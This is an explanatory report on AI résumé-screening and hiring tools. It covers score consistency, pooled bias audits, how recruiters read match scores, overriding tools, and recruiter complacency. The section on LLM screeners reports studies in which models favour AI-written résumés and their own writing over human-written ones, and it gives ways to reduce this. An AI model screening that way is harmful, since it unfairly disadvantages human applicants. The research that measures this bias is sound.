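A score calculated by fixed rules can still vary if a language model supplies the inputs. PageUp describes its scoring as consistent and repeatable, but also warns that language models can produce variable results. If a model finds eleven skills in a résumé on Monday and ten on Tuesday, the same rules will give two different scores.

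Consistency is the easiest of these qualities to check, because checking it requires no information about who would do the job well. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of validity. A tool that gave every applicant a score of 70 would be perfectly consistent, but it would not help recruiters choose among them.

### AI that favours AI-written applications

A good tool should also ignore differences in wording that are unrelated to the job. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that LLM screeners that were better at ranking candidates by competence did not necessarily make the same decisions when only the resume's presentation changed.

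Privacy International compared each staff member's own CV with one written by ChatGPT, and both platforms tended to score the ChatGPT version higher. One of the ChatGPT CVs still had a placeholder where the degree and university should have been. On Talenteria, the best-scoring AI-written CV beat the worst-scoring human one by 3.67 points out of 10, though comparing extremes exaggerates the typical gap.

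The test can't show that the software favoured AI writing as such, because the researchers pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT when they asked for the CV (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). The result fits well with Talenteria's explanation that a CV tailored to the listing contains more matching terms.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested more directly whether a model prefers its own writing. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common and had seven language models produce their own versions with the same underlying content. Each model then chose the stronger of two versions, its own and another. Bias was how often a model chose its own version minus how often it chose the other, so a model that picks its own in 84 of 100 pairs has a bias of 68%. After controlling for content quality, they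 found biases of 68% to 88% against human-written résumés in the major models.

They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. The paper's introduction gives a wider range of 15% to 68%. When both résumés came from AI, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own version to one by LLaMA 3.3-70B, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own résumés to those of other models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using AI at all, rather than the employer's model in particular.

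Pagan and colleagues found much smaller effects in a setting closer to ordinary screening. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points out of 10. When they were also given the CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12. Some self-preference remained. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially nothing extra. For comparison, the models scored the stronger group of candidates 2.25 points above the weaker group on the CV alone.

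The two designs probably explain much of the difference. When a model chooses between two versions of the same résumé, even a slight preference for one style can decide every comparison. When it scores whole applications that describe different careers, the same preference moves the score a little and changes the outcome only for candidates whose scores are nearly equal. Pagan and colleagues estimated that, in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places because of which model wrote their letters. They counted candidates as strong if the text of their CVs closely resembled the job description, which is a rough stand-in for merit.

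They traced most of the preference to measurable features of the writing, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement, and found little sign of any other "fingerprint". An employer can check for the same problem by submitting one career history in several versions, some written by different chatbots and one by a person. The test should include all the documents the employer normally uses, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when it was given only letters and the least biased when it was also given CVs. If the test shows a bias, the employer may be able to reduce it. Xu and colleagues cut the preference for AI-written résumés by more than half by telling the model to ignore who wrote them, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

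### How a tool can pass a bias audit and still disadvantage a group

Bias audits in the United States commonly compare how often a tool recommends people from different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group and the difference is statistically significant. The result depends on which applications the auditor puts together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford University's AI institute, illustrates this with warehouse and finance jobs. With invented numbers, the example could look like this:

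| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.20 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

The tool passes easily on the combined figures, although it recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at only two-thirds of the white rate.

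Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates is 90% of the highest, so the tool passed, as it had in an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

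They then applied the rule to each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 10.6% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI reports the 25.87% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-recommended group, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

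About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the study may have missed other affected positions. The data also come from games played before 2023, and today's résumé screeners may behave differently. In Castleman and colleagues' test, some language models favoured Black candidates and women for software engineering jobs. But pooled results can hide differences between jobs at any vendor that serves many employers, so an employer should ask for results for its own kind of job.

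An employer should also ask for error rates by group. Recommendation rates show whom a tool selects, but not whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. An employer would want to know how often the tool rejects people in each group who could do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues could not calculate these rates because they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

Even the group labels need checking. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, based on the British regulator's audits of recruitment tool providers, describes sourcing tools that infer candidates' gender, ethnicity or age. If a vendor guesses these characteristics, wrong guesses will distort its error rates by group.

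### Evidence from another job or an older version

Good results for one job may not carry over to another. Castleman and colleagues found that models' accuracy varied by occupation, and that they had more trouble when two résumés were similar. Choosing among ten good finalists is therefore a harder task for a tool than removing obviously unsuitable people.

Employers may also share a model without knowing it. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that screened applicants for more than one company. A buyer should ask whose employees or records the vendor used to build the model and whether anyone has tested it on applicants like the buyer's own.

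A tool's settings can also affect its scores. In one Privacy International test, researchers added a requirement for any one of six languages to the legal officer listing on Manatal. The candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV mentioned no language skills. The software may have inferred that the candidate knew English because the CV was written in English, but its output included no explanation.

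Evidence also goes out of date. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a different AI model or scoring method. A validation study that follows new staff for a year could describe a version that the vendor replaced eleven months earlier. The employer can at least ask which version the vendor tested, and rescore a fixed set of old applications after each update to see whether the ranking has changed.

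### Reading a 92% match

A recruiter without this evidence still has to form an opinion of the tool. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how people do this in its trustworthiness assessment model. A person can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness, so she infers it from pieces of information called cues. Her perception is accurate only if the cues are relevant to the system's quality, they are available to her, she notices them, and she interprets and weighs them correctly.

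A recruiter hiring a payroll manager might see "92% match" beside an applicant's name because the software found evidence in the résumé of eleven of the twelve skills it took from the job description. The missing skill could be filing year-end tax returns, which the person hired will have to do alone.

In Schlicker and colleagues' model, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well its characteristics fit a particular user's standards. The tool does well if the recruiter wants to find résumés that mention most of the listed skills. It does much worse if she wants to know who can run the payroll from the first day, because it gives an essential skill the same weight as a minor one.

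The recruiter sees the number, a green label, a fluent paragraph about the applicant and the vendor's logo. The number is related to how many skills the résumé mentions, but the label only repeats the number, and the logo is at best weakly related to accuracy. The most relevant evidence would be a study validating the tool for payroll staff, but nobody has done one, so even a careful recruiter doesn't have that evidence to use.

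A help page explains how the software calculates the score, so that cue is available. But the recruiter never opens the page, because she would have to click a small link to find it and she has 60 applications to read before lunch.

Finally, she has to interpret what she sees. She takes "92% match" to mean that the applicant has a 92% chance of doing the job well. Suppose the employer had run the trial of 200 new staff described earlier with this tool, and found that 62% of those who scored 90 or more did well, compared with 48% of the others. Her view of the tool would then be far too favourable, even though the software had counted the skills correctly.

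She may also read too much into small differences. With twelve skills, the next possible score below 92% is 83%, so a nine-point lead over another applicant is a difference of one skill. The applicant with the lower score may be the one who can file the tax returns.

The remedy depends on where the assessment went wrong. Training the recruiter won't help if no validation study exists. If she missed the help page, the vendor could put the explanation beside the score. If she misread the percentage, the screen could show "11 of 12 listed skills found" and name the missing one.

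### Which cues deserve weight

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that some prominent cues shape people's trust without reflecting how trustworthy the system is. A precise score is an example in hiring, since any program can display decimal places even if its scores aren't that precise. Talenteria scored some technologist applications 2.83, but its scores for unchanged CVs varied by much more than a hundredth of a point.

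A fluent summary is also weak evidence that a tool is reliable. Both platforms that Privacy International tested wrote a summary of how each candidate matched the job, and the wording differed between identical candidates. Talenteria gave one applicant 7 out of 10 although its summary listed less than three years of relevant experience, below a seven-year threshold for a higher score. A recruiter can check the facts in such a summary against the CV, but she can't tell from it how the software arrived at a 7. Experimenters have directly tested whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations.

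A vendor's claim deserves weight only if it comes with details that someone could check. Calling a tool "validated" means little unless the vendor also says for which job, on how many people and against what outcome. A local validation study and error rates by group are much better cues, because a poor tool would struggle to do well on either. Independent testing helps for the same reason, provided it tested what the recruiter needs to know.

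Much of what a recruiter knows about a tool comes from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call this information secondary cues, and point out that each person who passes it on judges the system by their own standards. Suppose an auditor pools a vendor's data on finance and warehouse jobs and finds no adverse impact. The vendor advertises that its product passed a bias audit, the head of human resources repeats this at a staff meeting, and a recruiter who fills finance posts concludes that the tool is fair. Everyone may have repeated the result honestly, but nobody mentioned that the audit had combined the two kinds of job.

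A recruiter's own experience with the tool can also mislead her. Earlier research reviewed by Schlicker and colleagues found that a few personal experiences affect lay people's opinion of a system more than large-scale test results do. Early errors also seem to affect opinion more than later ones. A recruiter may write off a good tool after one terrible suggestion in her first week, or trust a poor one because the first three candidates it suggested were excellent.

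A recruiter can check whether a tool scores consistently by submitting the same CV several times, or by changing only its wording. If the score changes a lot, she has good reason to doubt small differences between applicants. Even if it stays the same, she still doesn't know whether high scorers do better work.

It is much less clear how much weight recruiters give these cues. Schlicker and colleagues based their theoretical model on earlier psychological research and did not test it on recruiters. *Trustworthy enough?*, a later study by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, applied the model to medical assistants based on language models. Participants differed in their standards and in how they found and used cues, and third-party involvement in developing and testing the system strongly influenced their judgements. Recruiters may respond to independent testing in the same way, but they have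 a different task and usually get less feedback on their decisions.

The tests of hiring tools don't show whether recruiters can tell a good tool from a poor one, because they examined the software rather than the people using it. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how hiring managers used pymetrics's recommendations. A direct experiment would give recruiters either a valid tool or a poor one, and randomly vary whether they saw "92% match" or "11 of 12 listed skills found", with or without a validation report. If recruiters read the cues well, those who received the report should rely more on the valid tool and less on the poor one than those who did not. If the percentage raised reliance on both tools equally, it would be making recruiters more confident without helping them tell the two apart.

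## Do recruiters distrust algorithms, and what does overruling them cost?

Recruiters tend to say they trust advice from a person more than advice from an algorithm. Their choices do not always match what they say, and in one experiment bad advice influenced recruiters more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. In most of the studies that tracked outcomes, people who used their own judgement in place of a formula or test score made less accurate predictions or worse hires. But most of those studies used much simpler tools than the ones now on sale.

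### How recruiters responded to good and bad advice

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an online experiment with 694 people in France who took part in hiring at work. About half had done so for at least three years. Only 5% regularly used software that gives recommendations, and 63% had never used it.

Each participant read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two fictitious résumés. One résumé matched the advertisement exactly. The other was weaker on experience, education, languages and management skills. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into five groups:

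- One group received no advice.
- Two groups read advice from the head of a recruitment agency that the employer had used several times before. In one group he favoured the better résumé, and in the other the weaker one.
- Two groups saw a recommendation from HR Predict, an invented start-up whose software supposedly used machine learning to rank applicants by how well they matched the job. Again, it favoured the better résumé in one group and the weaker one in the other.

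Participants rated their trust in the advice on a nine-point scale, scored each résumé on a ten-point scale and chose one of the two. The published regression results imply these averages:

| Advice | Trust in the advice | Better résumé's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.54 |
| Algorithm, favouring the better résumé | 6.63 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm, favouring the weaker résumé | 6.50 | −0.20 |
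| Expert, favouring the better résumé | 7.11 | 0.77 |
| Expert, favouring the weaker résumé | 6.90 | 0.32 |

Recruiters trusted the expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on average. But all four trust ratings were well above the middle of the scale, so "distrust" is too strong a word. Recruiters trusted the algorithm's wrong advice almost as much as its right advice, which suggests that many did not recognise the wrong advice as wrong.

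The recruiters' choices followed a different pattern, shifting more with the algorithm's advice than with the expert's. Without advice, 35.8% of recruiters ranked the weaker résumé first. That share was 40% when the expert recommended it, a rise small enough to be due to chance, and 55.4% when the algorithm recommended it.

More than a third of recruiters preferred the weaker résumé with no prompting, so the 55.4% figure overstates the algorithm's effect. A better estimate is the rise of about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, about three in ten of the recruiters who would otherwise have chosen the stronger résumé switched to the weaker one.

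In this experiment, the algorithm's bad advice hurt recruiters' choices much more than its good advice helped them. Good advice increased the better résumé's lead by only 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, even though many recruiters chose badly without help.

### Why a less trusted source can have more influence

Recruiters trusted the algorithm less than the expert but still relied on it. One reason may be that each recruiter saw advice from only one source, so the difference in trust is between groups of recruiters who never had to choose between the two. A recruiter who rates their trust in an algorithm at 6.5 out of 9 may trust it enough to follow it, even if other recruiters trust an expert more.

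The two résumés were also close in quality. Unaided recruiters scored the better one only about half a point higher, so a small influence could reverse their ranking. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that participants may have assumed the software had noticed something they had missed. That assumption would be reasonable with a good tool, but it would also lead people to follow a bad one, even if they weren't particularly enthusiastic about algorithms.

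The form of the advice may have mattered too. The expert's view came as excerpts from a telephone conversation, while the software ranked applicants by a matching rate. Recruiters may have responded to the ranking's apparent precision rather than to its being produced by a machine. An experiment that presented advice from both sources in the same wording could separate these explanations.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also tested whether personality predicted recruiters' trust in the algorithm. They measured the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) roughly, with only ten questions. The strongest predictor of trust was a recruiter's willingness to trust automation in general, and none of the five traits significantly predicted trust once the analysis allowed for it. When the algorithm was wrong, extraverted recruiters trusted it somewhat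 more (a correlation of 0.21) and those high in neuroticism somewhat less (−0.19).

Recruiters who were confident in their own hiring ability trusted the algorithm more, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Older recruiters and those who had used such software at work trusted it slightly less.

In a further analysis, conscientious recruiters were less likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended the weaker résumé. Recruiters who had screened more applications over more years were, if anything, more likely to follow it, and so were those who thought their own judgement better than the algorithm's. A recruiter's stated trust in the recommendation did not reliably predict whether she followed it. These results are tentative, partly because the paper reports a sample of 156 recruiters in the text and 287 in the table, but they give employers little reason to assume that experienced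 or self-assured staff will resist bad advice.

### When recruiters see both kinds of advice

An earlier experiment found that recruiters' choices favored human advice. Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, gave 135 recruitment professionals 20 hiring choices for a pharmacologist's job. The candidates differed in their score from a hiring algorithm, how strongly a co-worker recommended them, and gender. Varying these features together lets researchers work out how much of one a person will give up to get more of another.

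Recruiters accepted a lower algorithm score if the co-worker's recommendation was as strong as possible. The candidate's gender made no difference to their decisions.

This result is compatible with the French one. The recruiters in Oberst and colleagues' study could weigh a colleague's recommendation against the software's, whereas the French recruiters had advice from one source or none. A recruiter may favor a colleague's recommendation when it conflicts with the software's, but follow the software when it provides the only advice available. Much routine screening resembles the French experiment, since a recruiter working through a long list of applicants sees a score beside each name but no colleague's opinion.

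Neither experiment establishes algorithm aversion, because neither shows that the algorithm was as accurate as the person. The pharmacologist candidates were fictitious, so nobody could tell whether the co-worker or the algorithm judged them better. In practice, a colleague who has worked with a candidate may well know more than a score reflects. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and neither used a working product.

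### Proposed causes of the preference for people

People may lose trust in algorithms because they see them make mistakes. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when the human also made mistakes. Recruiters see only some hiring errors, because they find out about bad hires but not about mistaken rejections.

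Seeing errors could explain why recruiters who had used such software trusted the algorithm less, although the researchers did not ask about their experiences. Seeing errors could not have had much effect within the French experiment, because participants never learned that any recommendation was wrong. This may be one reason they resisted bad advice so little.

Losing discretion is another possible cause. In an online experiment by Kübler (2022) and co-authors, participants who played managers preferred to decide themselves which of two workers to hire for a task, rather than delegate the decision to an algorithm. A recommendation tool leaves the decision to the manager, so people who refuse to delegate hiring to software may still follow its recommendations. The preference does not prove that the managers wanted control, however, because they may have thought they would decide better.

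Some recruiters may believe that each applicant is unique and that no general rule can judge them fairly. The research that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux reviewed found that people prefer human judgement when a task seems subjective, involves morality or affects someone's fate, and hiring meets all three conditions. They cite work by Langer and colleagues in which participants considered a human selector more trustworthy than an automated one. Langer and colleagues' explanation was that ethical decisions seem to need human abilities.

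Recruiters may also fear for their jobs. If a score works just as well without them, an employer has less reason to pay for their judgement. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux measured neither this fear nor the belief that applicants are unique, so their results cannot show how much either contributes to distrust. The causes also call for different remedies. An employer could show a recruiter who has seen two bad recommendations how the tool performed on 500 applicants, but that would not reassure a recruiter who fears being replaced.

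### Combining information by formula or by judgement

Suppose a recruiter has a test score, a school grade and an interview rating for every applicant. She can study each file and form an overall impression, which psychologists call holistic or clinical judgement. Or she can apply the same formula to everyone, which is known as mechanical combination. Neumann (2021) gives the simplest example, weighting the three results equally and adding them up.

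*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies, dated 1943 to 2003, that compared formulas with human judgment in assessing workers or students. The formulas were mostly averages or weighted sums of test results, interview ratings and performance in work exercises, and none was software that reads résumés.

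The researchers measured each method by the correlation between its predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, which nine of the samples covered, the correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for judgement. Suppose an employer hires the 30% of applicants predicted to perform best, and counts a hire as good if he would perform better than the average applicant. Choosing at random would give 50 good hires in every 100. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, judgement would give about 63 and the formula about 71.

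The advantage was smaller for some other outcomes. A formula predicts better for the people it was fitted to than for others, so Kuncel and colleagues also calculated stricter estimates for new applicants. In these estimates, the formula's figure for job performance fell from 0.44 to 0.40, still well above the figure for judgement. For promotion, both methods scored 0.36.

In many of the studies, the experts predicted worse than the formula even though they had more information and knew the jobs and organisations. Kuncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistency. For example, suppose Clara scores 8 on the test, 6 for her grades and 5 in the interview, while David scores 5, 6 and 8. A formula that weights the three equally gives both an average of 6.33. A recruiter who finds Clara's test score remarkable and counts it twice, but doesn't do this for other candidates, raises her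 average to 6.75. Such adjustments sometimes reflect insight, but on average they make predictions worse. In earlier research, a formula that copied an expert's usual weights predicted better than the expert did.

This is also the best argument against the idea that recruiters need to weigh each applicant individually. Applicants differ, but recruiters are not good at judging whose test result deserves extra weight.

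The research has two limits as evidence about current tools. It compared a formula alone with a person alone, so it didn't test recruiters who see a recommendation and can overrule it. Much of a formula's success also comes from treating identical applicants identically, which some recent software fails to do. Privacy International got varying scores when it submitted the same CV repeatedly, and a tool that inconsistent has lost part of the advantage that formulas had over people in these studies.

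### Managers who overrode a job test

Overruling a recommendation is harder to study than ignoring a formula, because it requires real managers who have the advice and are free to reject it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied such managers in *Discretion in Hiring*, at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers in jobs similar to data entry, test grading and call-centre work.

The tool was an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and how the applicant would handle situations at work. An algorithm weighted the answers by how well they had predicted performance in earlier workers, then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Employers encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but did not require them to follow it.

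Hoffman and colleagues first checked whether the test improved hiring. Sites introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it while controlling for site and date. They measured how long people stayed because turnover was the firms' main problem. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. People hired after a site adopted the test stayed about 25% longer.

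They then counted exceptions. Each time a manager hires someone, she makes one exception for every unhired applicant with a better rating (green is best, then yellow, then red). Her exception rate is her total divided by the most exceptions she could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose three green, two yellow and one red applicant compete for two jobs, and she hires one green and one yellow. She makes two exceptions because she hired the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens. She could have made at most seven, by hiring the red applicant and a yellow one, so her rate is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

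The researchers used this measure to test why managers overrode the colours. Managers make exceptions when they have good private information, but also when they have prejudices or mistaken beliefs. If good information were the only reason, the managers who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires.

Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter, which is at least six days of a 99-day stay. The test also helped less at sites that made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

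Managers' exceptions might be a sensible response to a weak set of green applicants. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Compared with the red applicants chosen ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to conclude much from.

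Managers might also have been looking for fast workers rather than people who would stay. Hourly output was available for about a quarter of the hires, and among them there was no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The study still isn't an experiment, since the researchers did not randomly assign some managers to follow the colours. They also could not see job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show exceptions. The results held in cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely but still possible.

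The results also do not show that each exception was a mistake. A manager with a high exception rate may have made ten poor exceptions and two excellent ones. Managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own information may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

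### Adding an AI interview

Newer tools collect information as well as score it. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues studied one such tool with about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job at micro1, which sells AI interviews. They randomly assigned about 70% of the applicants to an AI interview and the rest to résumé screening.

For the résumé group, recruiters saw the application materials and a 0-to-100 score from a keyword-based algorithm. For the other group, they saw the kind of AI interview report described earlier instead of the score. The interview included a short coding task.

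Recruiters chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a human who did not know which group each candidate came from. In the AI group, 19 people (54%) passed, compared with 12 (34%) in the résumé group.

With so few finalists, the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 points. The paper's table marks the difference as significant at the 5% level, but at 1.7 standard errors it is too small to qualify. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, which is significant at that level.

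Even if the difference is real, several things could have caused it:

- *Motivation.* Only 24% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it, and those willing to spend 40 minutes on it may have been keener. Applicants in the résumé group faced no such hurdle.
- *Extra information.* A 40-minute interview tells a recruiter things that a résumé does not. A human interviewer asking the same questions might have helped as much.
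- *The software's own filter.* Only 286 people met its pass marks, and recruiters chose from those. No group went to the final interview on the software's ranking alone, so the recruiters' contribution is unknown.

All 1,108 candidates in the same team's experiment had completed an AI interview, and the report still raised the pass rate by a similar amount. Self-selection by more motivated candidates therefore probably does not explain the whole effect.

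The 37,000-applicant experiment compared recruiters who had a keyword score with recruiters who had an interview report. Both groups had an algorithm, so the experiment did not test AI against people. It also did not compare recruiters who followed the report with those who overruled it, so unlike the job-test study, it cannot measure any harm from overruling. As in the team's other experiment, two of the four authors work for micro1 and nobody measured performance on the job.

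### When an override is justified

Recruiters often defend overruling a tool by saying they have information it lacks, and sometimes they do. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information that CVs and other quantitative measures missed. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at gathering information about candidates but worse at combining it.

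In the AI-interview experiment, recruiters may have improved on the AI's screening. Five months later, about 23% of everyone who had passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with between 35% and 40% of the 35 people recruiters had picked from that group. Aka and colleagues credit the AI report with helping recruiters find the best people, but the recruiters' own judgement could also explain the difference. The numbers are small, and getting another job is an indirect sign of ability.

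But extra information justifies an override only if it is good enough to outweigh the tool's record. The recruiter in the earlier worked example disagreed with her tool in 70 of 200 cases. The tool was right in 50 of those and she was right in 20. If she knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should follow the tool, because the odds are 5 to 2 in its favour.

Now suppose she phones a former employer whenever she disagrees with the tool. Suppose also that the employer contradicts something important in the application in 30% of the cases where the tool is wrong, but in only 5% of those where it is right. On average, this would happen in 6 of the 20 cases where the tool is wrong and 2.5 of the 50 where it is right. If she overrode the tool only then, she would be right about 71% of the time.

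A vague good or bad feeling about the applicant is much less useful. If she has one in 60% of the cases where the tool is wrong and 50% of those where it is right, she will have it in 12 cases where the tool is wrong and 25 where it is right. Overriding the tool on that basis would be right only 32% of the time. For an override to be right more often than not, the evidence behind it must be more than two and a half times as common when this tool is wrong as when it is right. The required ratio is higher for a more accurate tool and lower for a less accurate one.

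A recruiter will rarely know these percentages, but she can ask whether the tool already used the fact she has in mind. If the score accounts for a two-year employment gap, marking the applicant down for the gap counts it twice. This doesn't apply to a lapsed licence, a requirement the hiring manager added yesterday or an error in how the software read the CV, because the score could not have reflected these correctly. She should also ask whether she would make the same exception for any other applicant with the same fact in their file. If not, she is probably changing the weights from one person to the next, as the experts did.

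An override is easier to justify when there is little evidence that the tool works. The managers in the job-test study rejected scores that had been shown to improve hiring for that kind of job. A recruiter who rejects an unvalidated match score gives up no known benefit, although her own judgement may be no better.

Recruiters also have to look for the information, and their effort may depend on the tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters working with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better. Experimenters have also tested what people do with knowledge that only they have.

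Kuncel and colleagues propose a compromise for employers who will not leave decisions to a formula. Experts would start from the formula's score, make only limited adjustments and record the reason for each one. The employer could then check which reasons led to better hires. If "the reference contradicted the CV" usually did and "not a cultural fit" did not, recruiters would know which exceptions to keep making. An employer with hundreds of similar jobs could learn this within a year or two, but one that hires six people a year will never have enough cases and will have to judge each reason on its merits.

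## Does a more accurate tool make recruiters less careful?

In the job-test study, managers who often overruled a useful tool made worse hires. But a recruiter can also trust a good tool so much that she stops checking it carefully. Suppose a tool makes 25 mistakes in 100 recommendations and she catches 15, leaving 10. Her employer then buys a better tool that makes only 15 mistakes in 100. If she checks less and catches only 3, 12 mistakes remain, so she makes worse decisions with the more accurate tool.

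Economists raised this possibility before anyone tested it on recruiters. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described a theory by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which giving AI too much authority reduces people's motivation. Human resources managers, for example, might put less effort into finding outstanding candidates. Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, built a mathematical model and tested it on professional recruiters. He concluded that an employer may sometimes get better decisions by giving recruiters a less accurate tool. The recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the less accurate tool, but the evidence that they made better decisions is weak.

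### When checking is worth the effort

In Dell'Acqua's model, an applicant is either good or not, and the recruiter must hire or reject him. Before she sees any advice, she thinks he is good with probability p. The tool then gives him a score s between 0 and 1. How informative the score is depends on the tool's precision, a:

probability density of score s = a × s^(a−1) for a good applicant, and a × (1−s)^(a−1) for any other

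When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the score is useless. As a rises, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and the others' near 0. The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to combine the score with her initial belief:

Pr(good, given s) = p × s^(a−1) ÷ [p × s^(a−1) + (1−p) × (1−s)^(a−1)]

She can now decide on the score alone or investigate the applicant herself. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and investigating subtracts C from that, where C is less than a half. Dell'Acqua assumes that investigating always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − C. Deciding on the score subtracts nothing, so it is worth the probability that the score indicates the correct decision. She therefore investigates only when the probability that the applicant is good lies between C and 1 − C.

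For example, suppose half of all applicants are good and C is 0.2. The recruiter investigates anyone whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%. When a is 2, that chance equals the score, so she investigates the 60% of applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.8. She judges the other 40% by their scores alone and gets a tenth of them wrong, which is 4% of all applicants, so her accuracy with the tool is 96%.

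| Precision (a) | Tool's accuracy alone | Applicants she investigates | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy if investigating is only 72% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

Under Dell'Acqua's assumption, the joint accuracy of recruiter and tool starts at 100% when the tool is useless, because the recruiter investigates everyone. It falls to a low of about 95.6% when the tool is right about 80% of the time, then rises again. Over part of the range, a better tool therefore produces worse decisions, which is the paradox behind his title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

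But the effect can be very small. Dell'Acqua's experiment compared tools that were right about 75% and 85% of the time. With these values of p and C, replacing the 75% tool with the 85% one lowers joint accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.9%. If investigating takes half as much effort, joint accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.4%.

The recruiter in this model is acting reasonably when she puts in less effort. Her payoff per applicant, after subtracting her effort, is 0.80 with the useless tool, 0.84 when a is 2 and 0.91 when a is 3. With each better tool, the effort she saves outweighs the accuracy she loses. An employer who also valued her time would prefer the better tool too, so the paradox matters only to an employer who cares about accuracy and gives little weight to her time.

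### When investigating does not reveal the answer

No recruiter can discover the truth about every applicant by reading more carefully. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that he assumes otherwise for simplicity, and argues that the same tension would remain if careful reading made recruiters more accurate but not perfect. Whether the tension would remain depends on how accurate the recruiter's own judgement is.

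In his experiment, recruiters without a tool made the right decision about 72% of the time. The last column of the table uses that figure and keeps the same rule for when she investigates. When a is 2, she investigates 60% of cases and gets 72% of those right. She gets 90% of the other 40% right, for a total of 79.2%. When a is 3, the total is 89.0%. With this figure, joint accuracy rises with every improvement in the tool, so the paradox disappears.

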